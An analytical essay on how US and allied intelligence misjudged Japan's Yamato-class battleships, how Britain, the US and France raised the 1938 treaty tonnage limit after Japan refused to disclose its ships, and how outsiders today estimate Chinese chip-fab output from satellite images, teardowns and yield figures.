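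American doubts that the ship was practical are harder to excuse, because the US Navy had apparently considered similar ships. The Auckland Star's *51,000-Ton Battleships?* (1938) reported from Washington that the navy had finished plans for ships of 43,200, 45,000 and 51,000 tons. It described the largest, with 18-inch guns, as "entirely feasible". The report was newspaper hearsay, but the Press Association's *Strong Cruisers* had reported the previous month that the navy had designs for 18-inch guns.

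A 60,000-ton ship probably seemed impractical because of the Panama Canal. *Strong Cruisers* put the limit for a battleship that could pass through it easily and safely at 38,000 to 40,000 tons. Japan had no canal to consider and had enlarged its docks. The same dispatch described the probable American reply to Japan as a 43,000-ton ship with twelve 16-inch guns that could still use the canal. In October 1939 the American attaché attributed almost exactly this ship to Japan. Pyke suspects mirror imaging, the assumption that a rival will do what one would do oneself. But the American planners may instead have been responding to the attachés in Tokyo, who already expected twelve guns in January 1938.

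ONI relied on old data even for *Nagato*, a ship that foreigners had known for two decades. It issued its sheet on the ship in October 1942, the month of the 35,000-ton estimate for *Yamato*. The figures dated from before the 1930s rebuild, so they were about 15 percent too low for weight and 16 percent too low for beam. The sheet also gave a speed of 26 knots, although American eavesdroppers had learned from the ship's radio traffic during trials in 1936 that it now made 25. A second ONI sheet repeated the old weight and beam. The Allies knew about the rebuilding. In March 1940 Churchill, then in charge of the Admiralty, told the British cabinet that all ten older Japanese capital ships had new engines and boilers and extra armor. Anyone who knew about the armor could have inferred that the ships were heavier, but nobody had corrected the sheets.

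ONI had no old measurements of *Yamato* to copy. In October 1942 it printed 35,000 tons, the Washington Treaty's limit. It may have used the limit for lack of anything better, although Japan had rejected it six years earlier and Rogers had warned that Japan would not return to it.

Early estimates were closer for two reasons. In 1936 the attachés had recent, fairly good information about what the Japanese navy wanted, and they considered a range of possible ships instead of settling on one. As the yards closed to outsiders and that information aged, analysts relied more on their idea of a normal battleship, and their figures drifted toward American ships and the old treaty limit. The early guesses also look better in hindsight, because in 1936 the same attachés and newspapers were discussing everything from 35,000 to 55,000 tons and from 16-inch to 21-inch guns, and nobody could have known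 which figures to believe.

### Access or judgment

Historians disagree about whether the Americans lacked information or misjudged what they had. Earlier historians such as John Dower blamed racism, saying that American officers were unable to believe the Japanese could build such weapons. Pyke answers that prejudice would have spoiled the reports of the 1920s as much as those of the late 1930s, but the reports on Japanese air power were excellent while Japan let foreigners in and became poor once it shut them out. He concludes that secrecy was the root cause, and that analysts filled the gaps with stereotypes and the assumption that Japan would act as their own country would.

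Thomas Mahnken puts more weight on mirror imaging but also cites secrecy and the speed of technical change, according to Pyke's summary. Douglas Ford adds that the Americans' accurate picture of Japan's industrial weakness encouraged them to dismiss its navy. Ford's *Realistic Caution and Ambivalent Optimism*, on American war planning, lists doubts about Japanese technology among the misperceptions but treats Japanese secrecy and the lack of any firm Japanese plan before autumn 1941 as the main obstacles to accurate assessment. The title of Muir's article on the battleships, *Rearming in a Vacuum*, also suggests missing information. Prados's account, which NavWeaps follows, suggests a different problem in the later war years, when ONI repeatedly did not accept good evidence.

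Pyke's explanation fits the period up to 1943 well, and Prados's evidence fits 1944. Before the Truk photograph, no analyst could have calculated *Yamato*'s weight. Afterward ONI had the photograph, an expert estimate of 60,000 tons and a prisoner who had worked for the fleet's commander. Slow updating does not explain the bulletin of August 1944, which argued against the larger gun instead of repeating an old figure.

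Before the war, the US Navy also misjudged some of the little information it had. In April 1940 the American attaché correctly reported, based on sightings of two of the ships, that the *Mogami* cruisers now had ten 8-inch guns. The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance dismissed the report because it believed the hulls could not bear the weight of the turrets. The same month, the attaché urged Washington to take seriously the many reports that Japanese destroyers carried 24-inch torpedoes. ONI accepted this three years later.

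Some American officers were also better informed than others. According to Morison, intelligence officers at Pearl Harbor and with the Seventh Fleet had a good idea of the ships' size early in 1944. The wrong figures lasted longest in the bulletins and handbooks that ONI printed for other officers.

### What the error cost

Japan had hidden the guns so that the United States would not build a ship to match them. The American navy designed one class that could have fought *Yamato* on even terms, the *Montana* class, with twelve 16-inch guns. The navy kept delaying construction because it needed the steel for aircraft carriers, and it cancelled the class in July 1943.

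James Wirtz, writing in Military Strategy Magazine (2022), describes the *Montana* as a deliberate response to *Yamato*'s 18-inch guns. This is unlikely, because wartime American estimates gave the Japanese ships 16-inch guns until 1944, except for a Pacific Fleet listing of 17.7-inch guns in the spring of 1943, a few months before the *Montana* was cancelled. The *Montana*'s designers may well have been responding to a large Japanese battleship, but probably not to one they knew had 18-inch guns.

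Muir argues that ignorance of the Japanese ships led the United States to rearm against "irrelevant benchmarks", namely the expiring treaties and British ships that it would never fight. Pyke accepts this only in part. The treaties still bound American designers in the late 1930s, and the new battleships needed speed above all, to escort carriers and catch Japan's fast *Kongō*-class battleships, so better knowledge of *Yamato* might not have changed the American designs much.

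The error mattered little in the fighting because *Yamato* and *Musashi* were mostly idle during the decisive years of the war, and aircraft sank them both. But the error would have hurt an American captain who relied on ONI's handbook in a fight with *Yamato*. Wirtz puts the weight of its broadside, the shells from all its main guns fired at once, at about 29,000 pounds, against 24,000 for an *Iowa*. Its guns also outranged the newest American ones by about 3,000 yards and those of the old battleship *Tennessee* by 8,000. Ships rarely hit anything near their guns' maximum range, however. *Yamato*'s longest hit came at about 34,500 yards, on the escort carrier *White Plains* in October 1944, though Pyke, who counts it as a hit, concedes that the shell probably never touched the hull.

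In April 1945 the US Navy sent six battleships, seven cruisers and 21 destroyers to meet *Yamato* in case its aircraft failed to find the ship. The aircraft found it, so the battleships did not fire.

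## How governments acted on suspicion without proof in 1938

By early 1938 the United States, Britain and France suspected, but could not prove, that Japan was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, the limit in their own treaty. No foreign officer had measured either hull, and several of the attachés' estimates may have come from one rumor. In February the three governments asked Japan directly, and it refused to answer. The refusal was beyond dispute, but it was only indirect evidence about the ships, since it mainly showed Japan's policy on secrecy. By the end of June the three had used it as grounds to raise their limit to 45,000 tons. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol signed June 30, 1938* lists 28 documents on the decision. Those that set out the American and French positions show that officials knew how little evidence they had and disagreed about whether it was enough.

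### Earlier questions about guns

Japan had turned down a narrower request twice in 1937. The 1936 treaty would lower the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches only if all the Washington powers agreed, and Britain first sought Japan's agreement informally. Moore, in *The Acting Secretary of State to the Ambassador in Japan (Grew)*, described the British aim in December 1936 as a "semi-official" assurance that Japan had no plans for ships with larger guns and would notify Britain before taking any step toward them. Japan's ambassador in London, Shigeru Yoshida, got no response from his government, apparently because Nagano, the navy minister, opposed the idea.

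Britain then made a formal request on 18 January 1937. According to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian, its ambassador in Tokyo was instructed to ask Japan to accept the 14-inch limit and to do nothing in practice that would lead the other powers to invoke the escalator clause. Japan answered that it opposed any limit on the quality of ships without a limit on their number, as Hull (1937) reported in *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Switzerland (Wilson)*. It gave its final refusal on 27 March, according to Hansard (1937), the record of debates in Parliament. By June, Duff Cooper, the minister in charge of the Admiralty, was telling the Commons that Britain and Japan no longer exchanged naval information (Hansard, 1937).

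The United States asked the same question that month. It had to choose guns for two battleships it had already begun, and in the U.S. State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Bingham)* it asked all the Washington powers whether they would keep to 14-inch guns. Japan declined again. A dispatch in the Otago Daily Times' *Gun Calibres* (1937) attributed this to the navy's attachment to "liberty and secrecy". The two American ships, *North Carolina* and *Washington*, got 16-inch guns.

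These refusals make Japan's 1938 refusal harder to interpret. Japan had objected to limits on the quality of ships without limits on their number since the London conference, nearly two years before it laid *Yamato*'s keel. It might well have refused in 1938 no matter what it was building.

### The notes of 5 February

On 5 February 1938 the American, British and French ambassadors in Tokyo delivered separate but similar notes. Officials in Washington insisted that these steps were simultaneous and parallel, not joint, according to the Press Association. The notes cited "persistent and cumulative reports" that Japan had begun, or intended to begin, building capital ships and cruisers outside the treaty limits. Without explicit Japanese assurances to the contrary, the reports "must be deemed to be authentic", as quoted in ibiblio's *Events Leading Up to World War II*.

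Britain wanted a reply by 20 February because it was about to publish its naval estimates and had to tell its treaty partners what it would build, according to Papers Past's *Text of Notes*. The British note ended by offering to consult Japan about future limits on tonnage and guns.

The three governments had thus told Japan in advance how they would interpret silence. This gave Japan a reason not to refuse, which was presumably the point, but it did not improve the governments' information. The reports of battleships were true, though they understated the tonnage. Other reports described very large, heavily armed cruisers, which Japan did not have. According to the Press Association's dispatch, American naval experts were more worried about these cruisers than about the battleships. Treating Japan's silence as confirmation would have supported the false reports as much as the true ones.

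### Japan's reasons for refusing

Japan replied on 12 February, in identical terms to Britain and the United States and in similar terms to France. According to Papers Past's *Details Refused*, Japan argued that exchanging information would not reduce armaments unless the powers also limited the size of their fleets, because a navy that could not build larger ships would build more ships. It also pointed out that it had never signed the treaty whose limits the notes invoked, and said it could not disclose its plans because its navy was small beside the British and American ones. A navy spokesman named Noda had made the last point the day before in the Evening Star (1938), saying that countries with smaller resources had more need to build special types of warship, and so more need of secrecy, which described *Yamato* fairly accurately.

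The Japanese government also saw no logic in assuming that a country was building oversize ships just because it would not describe its ships. Noda had complained that other powers would use Japan's silence as a pretext to expand their own fleets.

Japan's refusal did not prove that its ships were oversize, but it was evidence that they were, because a country building 35,000-ton ships would have lost little by confirming it and might have kept its rivals' ships small. How strong this evidence was depends on how likely Japan was to refuse even if its ships weren't oversize. To take invented figures, suppose an official thought there was a 70 percent chance that the ships were oversize, was sure that Japan would refuse if they were, and thought there was a 50 percent chance that it would refuse on principle if they weren't. The refusal should then have raised his estimate to about 82 percent.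 There was real evidence that Japan might refuse on principle. On the day the notes arrived, an official of the Japanese Admiralty said that giving such an assurance would be a step back toward the "yoke of the ratio system".

Japan's refusal also included no figures, so it was consistent with a ship of either 36,000 or 62,000 tons. It gave no hint of an 18-inch gun.

### What Articles 25 and 26 required

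Two articles of the 1936 treaty, in the text on NavWeaps, could release a member from its promises on battleships in peacetime.

| | Article 25 | Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | A power outside the treaty authorizes, builds or acquires a ship over the limits | In a member's own opinion, a change of circumstances materially affects its security |
| What the member may depart from | The limits on tonnage and guns, and its announced building program | Its announced building program |
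| For how long | The limits until the end of 1942, the program for the current year | The current year |
| Procedure | Notice with reasons, consultation, three months' wait | The same |

Neither article fitted the case well. Article 25 lifted the 35,000-ton limit, as the American navy wanted, but only on a condition that nobody outside Japan could verify. Any member could meet the condition in Article 26, because each judged its own security, but that article does not mention the limits on tonnage and guns. It also excludes any change of circumstances that Article 25 covers, so a government using it could not cite the Japanese battleships themselves and needed another grievance.

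The treaty named no one to decide whether an outsider's ship was too big. Under both articles, a member announced its reasons and the others consulted but could not stop it.

### The doubts in London and Washington

Johnson (1938) reported in *The Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson) to the Secretary of State* that Britain asked the United States on 18 February not to act before they had exchanged views. The British, American and French governments met in London on 1 March. Roger Cambon of the French embassy read out a statement that his government had "not itself been able to ascertain with certainty" that Japan was building ships of more than 35,000 tons. He asked the others to consider how the first departure from the treaty would affect the powers that still observed it. France had reason to worry, since its likely enemies in Europe could also build to a higher limit.

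Johnson also reported a last chance of getting an answer. The Japanese ambassador had called at the Foreign Office on his own initiative to ask what assurances would make escalation unnecessary. The British gave him tentative conditions:

- a statement that Japan had not built, was not building and did not presently intend to build any ship outside the limits while the treaty lasted;
- figures for the largest tonnage in each category and the largest gun;
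- due warning of any change.

Britain offered Japan similar information in return, and would tell Parliament only that the assurances were satisfactory, without publishing the figures. This dealt with much of Japan's stated worry about disclosure. But *Yamato* had been in its dock for almost four months, so Japan could not have given the first assurance honestly. The Foreign Office was not hopeful, but told the Americans that it at least "knew" the ambassador had reported the conversation to Tokyo. The quotation marks are Johnson's, and may mean that the British were reading the ambassador's cables.

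In Washington, the US Navy and Norman Davis, who had led the American delegation at the 1936 conference, disagreed about almost every aspect of escalation. *Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* sets out their positions in early March. The Navy wanted to act alone, so that no other government could restrict what it built, and to free itself from limits on every class of ship. Davis wanted to act with Britain and lift the limits only for the ships the United States meant to build. He argued that the two governments had jointly questioned Japan and received its answer, so they should draw the same conclusion from it. He also did not want the United States to take the lead in destroying a kind of limitation that it had largely invented.

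They also disagreed about which treaty article to use. The Navy apparently preferred Article 25. Davis thought the United States "could not certify" that Japan had authorized, built or acquired an oversize ship, and so had to use Article 26.

At first Hull took Davis's side on this point. On 8 March he wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)* (Hull, 1938), a telegram with President Roosevelt's "OK" in the margin, that escalation under Article 25 was open to serious objection because there was "no completely convincing evidence" of a Japanese ship outside the limits. But he argued that Japan's refusal to provide information definitely affected American security and was a change of circumstances that Article 25 did not cover, so it suited Article 26.

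Hull then had to construe the words "depart" and "departures" as applying to the size and guns of ships as well as their number. He must have meant the words in Article 26, since Article 25 already says this expressly. The reading was strained, because Article 26 allows a member to depart only from its "Annual Programmes of construction and declarations of acquisition". It let him avoid claiming a fact he could not prove, but the text did not clearly give him the right he claimed.

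### How Article 25 came to be used

The British draft of a notice, which the American embassy sent to Washington on 12 March, relied on Article 25. Within days, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, Hull accepted Article 25 on the condition that the other members agreed to it, though he repeated that the legal position would be "less vulnerable" under Article 26. He also warned that the United States might act alone if anyone dragged out the talks.

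The telegrams contain no reason for his concession beyond his wish to act jointly and quickly. But his other demands made Article 25 the natural choice. In the same telegram he ruled out fixing any upper limit on size or caliber for as long as the treaty lasted. He couldn't have secured that under Article 26, which applied only to the current year.

After his concession, the wording of the notice had to account for the missing evidence. Hull proposed giving Japan's refusal as the reason for escalating, since it left the members "no alternative" but to accept the reports of oversize ships. The British notice, as summarized in Papers Past's *Navy Strength*, instead gave the reports as the reason and the refusal as the ground for regarding them as "substantially correct". That version fitted Article 25 better because it based the case on the ships Japan was reported to be building, not on its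 refusal.

Britain and the United States published their notices on 1 April. They announced no new evidence and repeated the argument they had put to Japan on 5 February. The American notice covered gun caliber as well as tonnage. France did not invoke the clause and would not do so unless another European power exceeded 35,000 tons.

Nobody answered Davis's objection, but this did no practical harm. Japan was not a party to the treaty and could not complain of a breach, and no member entitled to object did so. If there had been a tribunal, or a member that wanted to keep the others to 35,000 tons, the Americans would have had to defend a claim that their own Secretary of State thought unproven.

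### Bargaining over a new limit

The notices started the three months of waiting and consultation, during which Article 25 required the members to try to keep any departures small. The British and French wanted a new ceiling. *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy) to the Secretary of State* describes a meeting on 12 April at which the French delegate feared that without one the continental navies would build larger battleships and eventually larger ships of other kinds. The delay embarrassed Lord Chatfield, the head of the Royal Navy, because Britain had to announce its program to Germany and the Soviet Union under separate agreements. He and his colleagues argued that any reasonable limit, even a high one, was better than none. The Americans would not name a figure. A dispatch in the National Library of New Zealand's *Size of Battleships* put the British preference at 42,000 tons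 and attributed the American reluctance to uncertainty about Japan's plans.

American designers were meanwhile working on a faster battleship, because the *South Dakota* class, designed to the old limit, now looked too slow to work with the fleet. According to Navy General Board, the first sketches, completed in early 1938, came out at just over 49,000 tons. On 3 May Hull told the London embassy that the United States could accept no limit below 45,000 tons and would keep the existing 16-inch maximum for guns. When the British tried again for less, Hull replied that the choice was 45,000 tons and 16 inches or no agreement, which would leave each power completely free.

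Hull wrote only that the 45,000-ton figure followed a careful study of American needs. It was slightly more than the 43,000 tons that officials in Washington had been attributing to the Japanese ships in February, which may be a coincidence. It was also less than the tonnage in the designers' first sketches, so it restrained the Americans a little.

Britain kept hoping that Japan would make it unnecessary to raise the 35,000-ton limit on battleships. Auckland Star's *Britain's Reply* (1938) reports that Britain repeatedly asked Tokyo, over the six weeks to the end of May, for some gesture that Japan would stay within the limit. Japan gave none. On 30 June the three powers signed a protocol raising the limit to 45,000 tons and leaving guns at 16 inches.

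Duff Cooper told the Commons that day, according to Hansard (1938), that 45,000 tons was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the powers could agree on. Britain did not intend to exceed 40,000 tons for the present and hoped the rest of Europe would do the same. Its two battleships of the 1938 program would have 16-inch guns. It laid both down in 1939 but, after war broke out, finished neither.

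### Germany's false answer

Germany signed a similar protocol with Britain on the same day, although *Bismarck*, then under construction, would end up well over its declared weight. Italy, whose *Littorio* class was also heavier than declared, joined the three-power protocol that December (UK Parliament, *Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938).

France's condition for staying at 35,000 tons, that no other European power exceed it, had therefore already failed when France set it. Papers Past's *New Battleships* still reported the condition, with Britain as the only exception, on the eve of the signing. Two governments that had answered falsely were treated as complying, while Japan's reply, which contained no lie, led to everyone being released from the limit. Governments relying on declarations could punish a refusal fairly easily, but they had no equivalent response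 to a false figure unless somebody could measure the ship.

### Whether Japan gained

Until the spring of 1938, Japan could build ships of any size while the treaty held its rivals to 35,000 tons. That limit would have lasted until the end of 1942, but Japan's refusal ended it four and a half years early. The refusal also helped the American government to present its own building as a response. On the day of the reply, the New York Times correspondent in Washington reported that only a refusal of funds by Congress would now stop the United States from building the largest navy in the world, and in early May the Senate approved 135,000 tons of new battleships, enough for three of 45,000 tons each, according to the Poverty Bay Herald's *New Ships Authorised* (1938).

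Japan's refusal probably affected the timing and the legal argument more than the decision to build. Roosevelt had asked Congress for more armaments on 28 January, before the notes to Japan went out, and the navy had been interested in faster battleships since late 1937. The New York Times correspondent thought the United States would escalate regardless of the outcome of its consultation with Britain and France.

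Japan still kept its lead in size and guns. *Yamato* was 38 percent heavier than the new limit its rivals had adopted in response, and its guns were two inches larger in caliber. The United States finished six battleships designed to the old 35,000-ton limit, and Britain five. In May 1939, an American appropriations bill authorized the keels of two 45,000-ton battleships. A report on Papers Past called the ships the world's largest, although *Yamato* had already been under construction for eighteen months.

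A truthful answer would have hurt Japan more than silence did, because the American navy, which already had designs for 18-inch guns, would have known exactly what it had to match. Lying might have served Japan better than silence, at least for a time, as it did Germany. But reports of large Japanese ships were so persistent that Washington might not have believed a figure of 35,000 tons, and Japan's position that it owed nobody information made it awkward to supply any.

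Japanese naval officers still presented escalation as a wrong done to Japan. On 1 April the Domei news agency reported their view that Japan would have to change its plans and build bigger ships if other countries exceeded 35,000 tons. Japan had laid the keel of a ship nearly twice that size five months earlier.

The protocol restrained the United States for only fifteen months. On 2 October 1939, a month after war began in Europe, Hull notified Britain that the United States was suspending all its obligations under the treaty. The 1938 limit therefore cannot explain why the later *Montana* class also got 16-inch guns.

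## What outsiders can learn about a chip factory

Governments that watch another country's chip industry can usually find its factories, but they have a much harder time determining how many working chips each one makes. Three governments were in a similar position in 1938, when they knew that Japan was building battleships but not how large the ships were.

A fab is a factory that makes computer chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that are 300 millimeters across in most modern plants. Machines print a circuit pattern on the wafer with light (lithography), etch it, add new material, and repeat the cycle many times. A finished wafer holds dozens or hundreds of dies, separate pieces of circuitry that the maker cuts apart and packages as chips. Chipmakers label each generation of the process in nanometers. The label is now closer to a brand name than a measurement, but a smaller number generally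 means more transistors in the same area. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chipmaking machines to China since 2022, and most attempts to assess fabs from outside concern Chinese ones.

### The building and its suppliers

A chip factory needs a clean room, a very large hall with filtered air, because a speck of dust can ruin a chip. Plants that supply purified water, gases and electricity surround it. All of this is visible from above and takes years to build.

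Three fabs at Guanlan, a suburb of Shenzhen near the headquarters of the Chinese electronics company Huawei, are among the best-documented examples. A *Financial Times* investigation of May 2025, summarized by the market research firm TrendForce, used satellite images to follow two of them from the start of construction in 2022. *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, from heise online, reports that the third, which the *Financial Times* attributed to Huawei itself, was already operating by the time of that investigation. That is about three years from groundbreaking to production. *Yamato* spent 33 months in its dock and 49 months from keel-laying to commissioning, so an observer has about as long to notice a fab as the attachés had to notice a battleship.

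The number of places to watch is also similar. An analyst in 1937 could narrow the Japanese yards able to build a battleship to about four. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites estimates by the research firm SemiAnalysis that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has been expanding its advanced production at fabs in Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing. Hua Hong, the second-largest, can now make 7-nanometer chips too, according to a Reuters report summarized in heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, though Reuters relied on people familiar with the work and not on pictures. But a battleship left its slipway or dock once the hull could float, so observers could count ships by counting hulls. A fab stays in place for decades, and its owner can replace the machines inside without changing the outside.

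Chipmaking machines come from a few companies, much as a battleship's guns and armor came from a few specialized plants. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only commercial maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Each costs around $250 million, weighs 180 tons and is about the size of a school bus. ASML has never sold one to a customer in China. Other tools come mainly from American, Japanese and Dutch firms, and their sales are a good clue to a buyer's plans. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a SemiAnalysis report that argues for tighter export controls, estimated that fabs linked to Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on foreign equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing two years earlier. That would have made them the world's fourth-largest buyer.

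Outsiders can learn from sales figures that a buyer has the tools, but not where it has put them. Patel and colleagues point out that a company can have a machine delivered to a warehouse and later move it into any fab. American toolmakers also ship from factories in Malaysia and Singapore, so American export records alone would omit part of the trade.

### Who owns the Huawei-linked fabs

Satellite images and corporate records revealed a group of fabs that outsiders connect with Huawei, but their ownership is still in dispute. In 2023 the American chip industry's trade association described a covert network of five, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions*. In May 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, counted nine at three companies. By July 2026 the alleged total was eleven, including, most recently, memory-chip plants run with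 the state-controlled company SwaySure, according to *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026). Huawei denies that the network exists. The rise from five to eleven is partly due to the counts covering different companies.

Rumors about the Guanlan site began in 2023, about a year after construction started, and the satellite study appeared about two years later. But sources told DIGITIMES that the fab the *Financial Times* had identified as Huawei's was probably SwaySure's. Although the images were good evidence that someone had built three large fabs there, the companies' names came from sources and documents.

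Ownership matters because American rules apply to named companies. A firm not on the US government's restricted list can import many advanced tools that its listed neighbor cannot. Patel and colleagues published satellite images of Pengjin High-Tech, an unlisted start-up, building its clean room across the street from PXW, a listed maker of advanced chips.

### What the fab makes

SMIC has two fabs joined by a wafer bridge, the industry's term for an enclosed overhead track that carries wafers between buildings. One fab makes advanced chips and is on the restricted list. The other may import tools because SMIC says it runs only older processes. Patel and colleagues argue that the two are in effect a single fab. Outsiders can see the bridge but not what crosses it, so they infer this from SMIC's motive and opportunity to run the fabs together.

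Foreign suppliers also depend on what the buyer tells them. Industry sources told the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, that two firms linked to Huawei, SiEn and Pensun, had bought advanced tools legally by promising to make only chips less advanced than 14 nanometers. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* quotes CSIS's account. A toolmaker has to get inside the clean room to check such a promise, whereas a naval treaty power could at least hope to see another's finished ship at sea.

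### Chips in the laboratory

The chips are much better evidence, because many go on sale. Anyone who buys a phone can have a laboratory examine its processor, roughly as the British examined the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* when it had to enter one of their dry docks. The laboratory strips off the packaging, photographs the circuit and cuts very thin slices through it for an electron microscope. It then measures the spacing of the smallest parts and compares it with the spacing in a chip whose maker it knows.

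TechInsights, a Canadian firm that analyzes chips commercially, made the discovery that first drew wide attention to SMIC's progress. In July 2022, its *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* reported that SMIC had apparently made a chip in a Bitcoin-mining machine using a 7-nanometer process. The most advanced SMIC process TechInsights had seen until then was 14 nanometers, according to its *How SMIC joined the ranks of Intel, TSMC, and Samsung*. The chip had been shipping since July 2021, according to 3DTested's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*, so the discovery came about a year after shipping began.

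The chip was a surprise partly because some people had not been paying attention. Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, objected that people in the industry had long known that customers were sending SMIC designs for this process. Having the chip in hand also did not settle whether its process should be called 7-nanometer. In September 2022 Jones, in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, compared three of its key spacings with those of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that leads the industry. Two matched TSMC's 10-nanometer process and the third was larger.

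Later discoveries were much faster, probably because the chips were in famous phones instead of a machine that few people buy:

- Huawei put the Kirin 9000S, made by SMIC in an improved 7-nanometer process called N+2, into a phone that went on sale at the end of August 2023. By 12 September Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023), in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, were citing it as evidence that export controls were failing.
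- Observers spent months guessing whether a later Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, was a 5- or 6-nanometer chip. TechInsights answered in December 2025, soon after the phone appeared. *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a further refinement of the 7-nanometer process that was still well short of the 5-nanometer chips made by TSMC and Samsung.
- Huawei unveiled its Mate 90 phones on 1 October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). Within a week reviewers had opened the Kirin 9050 Pro, the first chip to use Huawei's method of stacking one layer of circuitry on another. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, describes the lower layer as mostly memory cache and input-output circuits, which raised the question of how much computing circuitry Huawei had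 really stacked.

A good laboratory can measure a chip very precisely. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, calculated that the Kirin 9030 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimeter, against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, an improved version of its 7-nanometer process. They also found that SMIC had printed some layers in four stages where TSMC needed two, which adds cost and more chances for error. But they could not tell what kind of light was used to print a layer. If China starts making chips with an EUV machine of its own, a laboratory may have to infer this from smaller features or lower costs.

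The slices also don't show who supplied the machines. Koc and Hawkins (2024) reported in *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor* that SMIC had used American equipment to make the Kirin 9000S. Their report came out in March 2024, six months after the chip went on sale, and relied on people with knowledge of the matter. The process used to make a chip is also becoming a less reliable way to identify the factory. According to Ahmad and Wagner, the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its N+2 and N+3 processes to Hua Hong, so a chip with SMIC's features may soon come from another company's fab.

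China has tried to discourage this work. It put TechInsights on its "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, according to Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process*, but the firm published its Kirin 9030 findings two months later. Chips that a government keeps for its own computers would be much harder to obtain than chips sold in phones.

### Wafers and yield

A teardown of one chip cannot show how many others the fab made. That number depends on how many wafers the fab processes and on the yield, the share of chips that work.

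Suppose a fab processes 20,000 wafers a month with 60 large chips on each, or 1.2 million chips. Sixty is about as many as fit on a wafer if each chip is 850 square millimeters, close to the largest that current lithography machines can print. The same building and machines would produce 360,000 good chips a month at a yield of 30 percent and 720,000 at 60 percent.

The difference in yield can come from a small difference in cleanliness and precision. Epoch AI, a research group, explains that if defects fall evenly across a wafer, yield declines exponentially as chips get larger:

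share of chips that work = e^(−defects per cm² × chip area in cm²)

For a chip of 8.5 square centimeters, a yield of 30 percent means about 0.14 defects per square centimeter, and 60 percent means about 0.06. No outside observer could measure that difference. By the same formula, smaller chips have higher yields, which is why a designer might choose them. Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, combined two dies of about 665 square millimeters, and its successor uses two of about 400 square millimeters. If the larger die had a yield of 30 percent, the smaller one would reach about 48 percent in the same fab.

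Estimates of China's actual output vary widely. The estimates in the table come from the Tom's Hardware report on China's expansion plans and the Wccftech report on the CSIS findings, both mentioned above, and from Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*.

| Estimate by | Wafers a month | What it covers | Yield | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Nikkei* | under 20,000 | China's 7 nm and 5 nm chips, 2026 | no figure | Tom's Hardware |
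| SemiAnalysis | about 50,000 | SMIC's advanced chips, 2025 | no figure | Tom's Hardware |
| UBS | 30,000–50,000 | all Chinese chips at 28 nm and below, 2025 | no figure | Tom's Hardware |
| CSIS's sources | 50,000 (target) | SMIC's 7 nm chips, end of 2025 | 20% | Wccftech |
| Morgan Stanley | 7,000 | SMIC's wafers for AI chips, mainly Huawei's, 2025 | 30% | Wccftech |

The UBS figure includes older generations, which suggests that the bank would put 7-nanometer output well below SemiAnalysis's figure. Errors in wafer output and yield multiply, as errors in a ship's length, beam and draught did. At 60 chips per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month and a 20 percent yield give 240,000 good chips a month, while 50,000 wafers and a 30 percent yield give 900,000.

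SMIC, like the Japanese navy with its budgets, publishes totals that do not show exactly what it is building. Its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors in 2026 that monthly capacity would grow by about 40,000 wafers over the year, but that figure covers all generations of chip. He also said that some machines would stand idle because supporting equipment had not arrived, so an analyst who counted machine purchases would have overestimated production. Even an accurate wafer count would not show how the fab divides its wafers between phone processors and AI chips. Inspectors could check much of this from inside the fab, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes.

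Counting finished AI chips does not reveal a fab's output either. According to Epoch AI, a teardown found that the Ascend 910C contained dies made by TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Huawei had secretly obtained more than 2.9 million of these dies from TSMC, and estimates that it would ship 805,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times a figure of 200,000 then in circulation. That total exaggerated what Chinese fabs could make because many of the dies came from Taiwan, but it also left out dies that SMIC could have made and Huawei could not use because it was short of fast memory.

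### Machines built in secret

The EUV prototype in Shenzhen was invisible to nearly all of these methods. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) revealed it in December 2025. Former ASML engineers had completed the machine early that year, so it stayed secret for nearly a year, and the government program behind it was by then six years old. In April 2025, when the prototype probably already existed, ASML's chief executive said that China would need "many, many years" to develop the technology.

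The machine is many times larger than ASML's and fills almost a whole factory floor, but satellite images show only the building's roof. Recruits worked under false names and carried false identity cards. The builders took parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer's identity. Two people with knowledge of the project exposed it by talking to Reuters.

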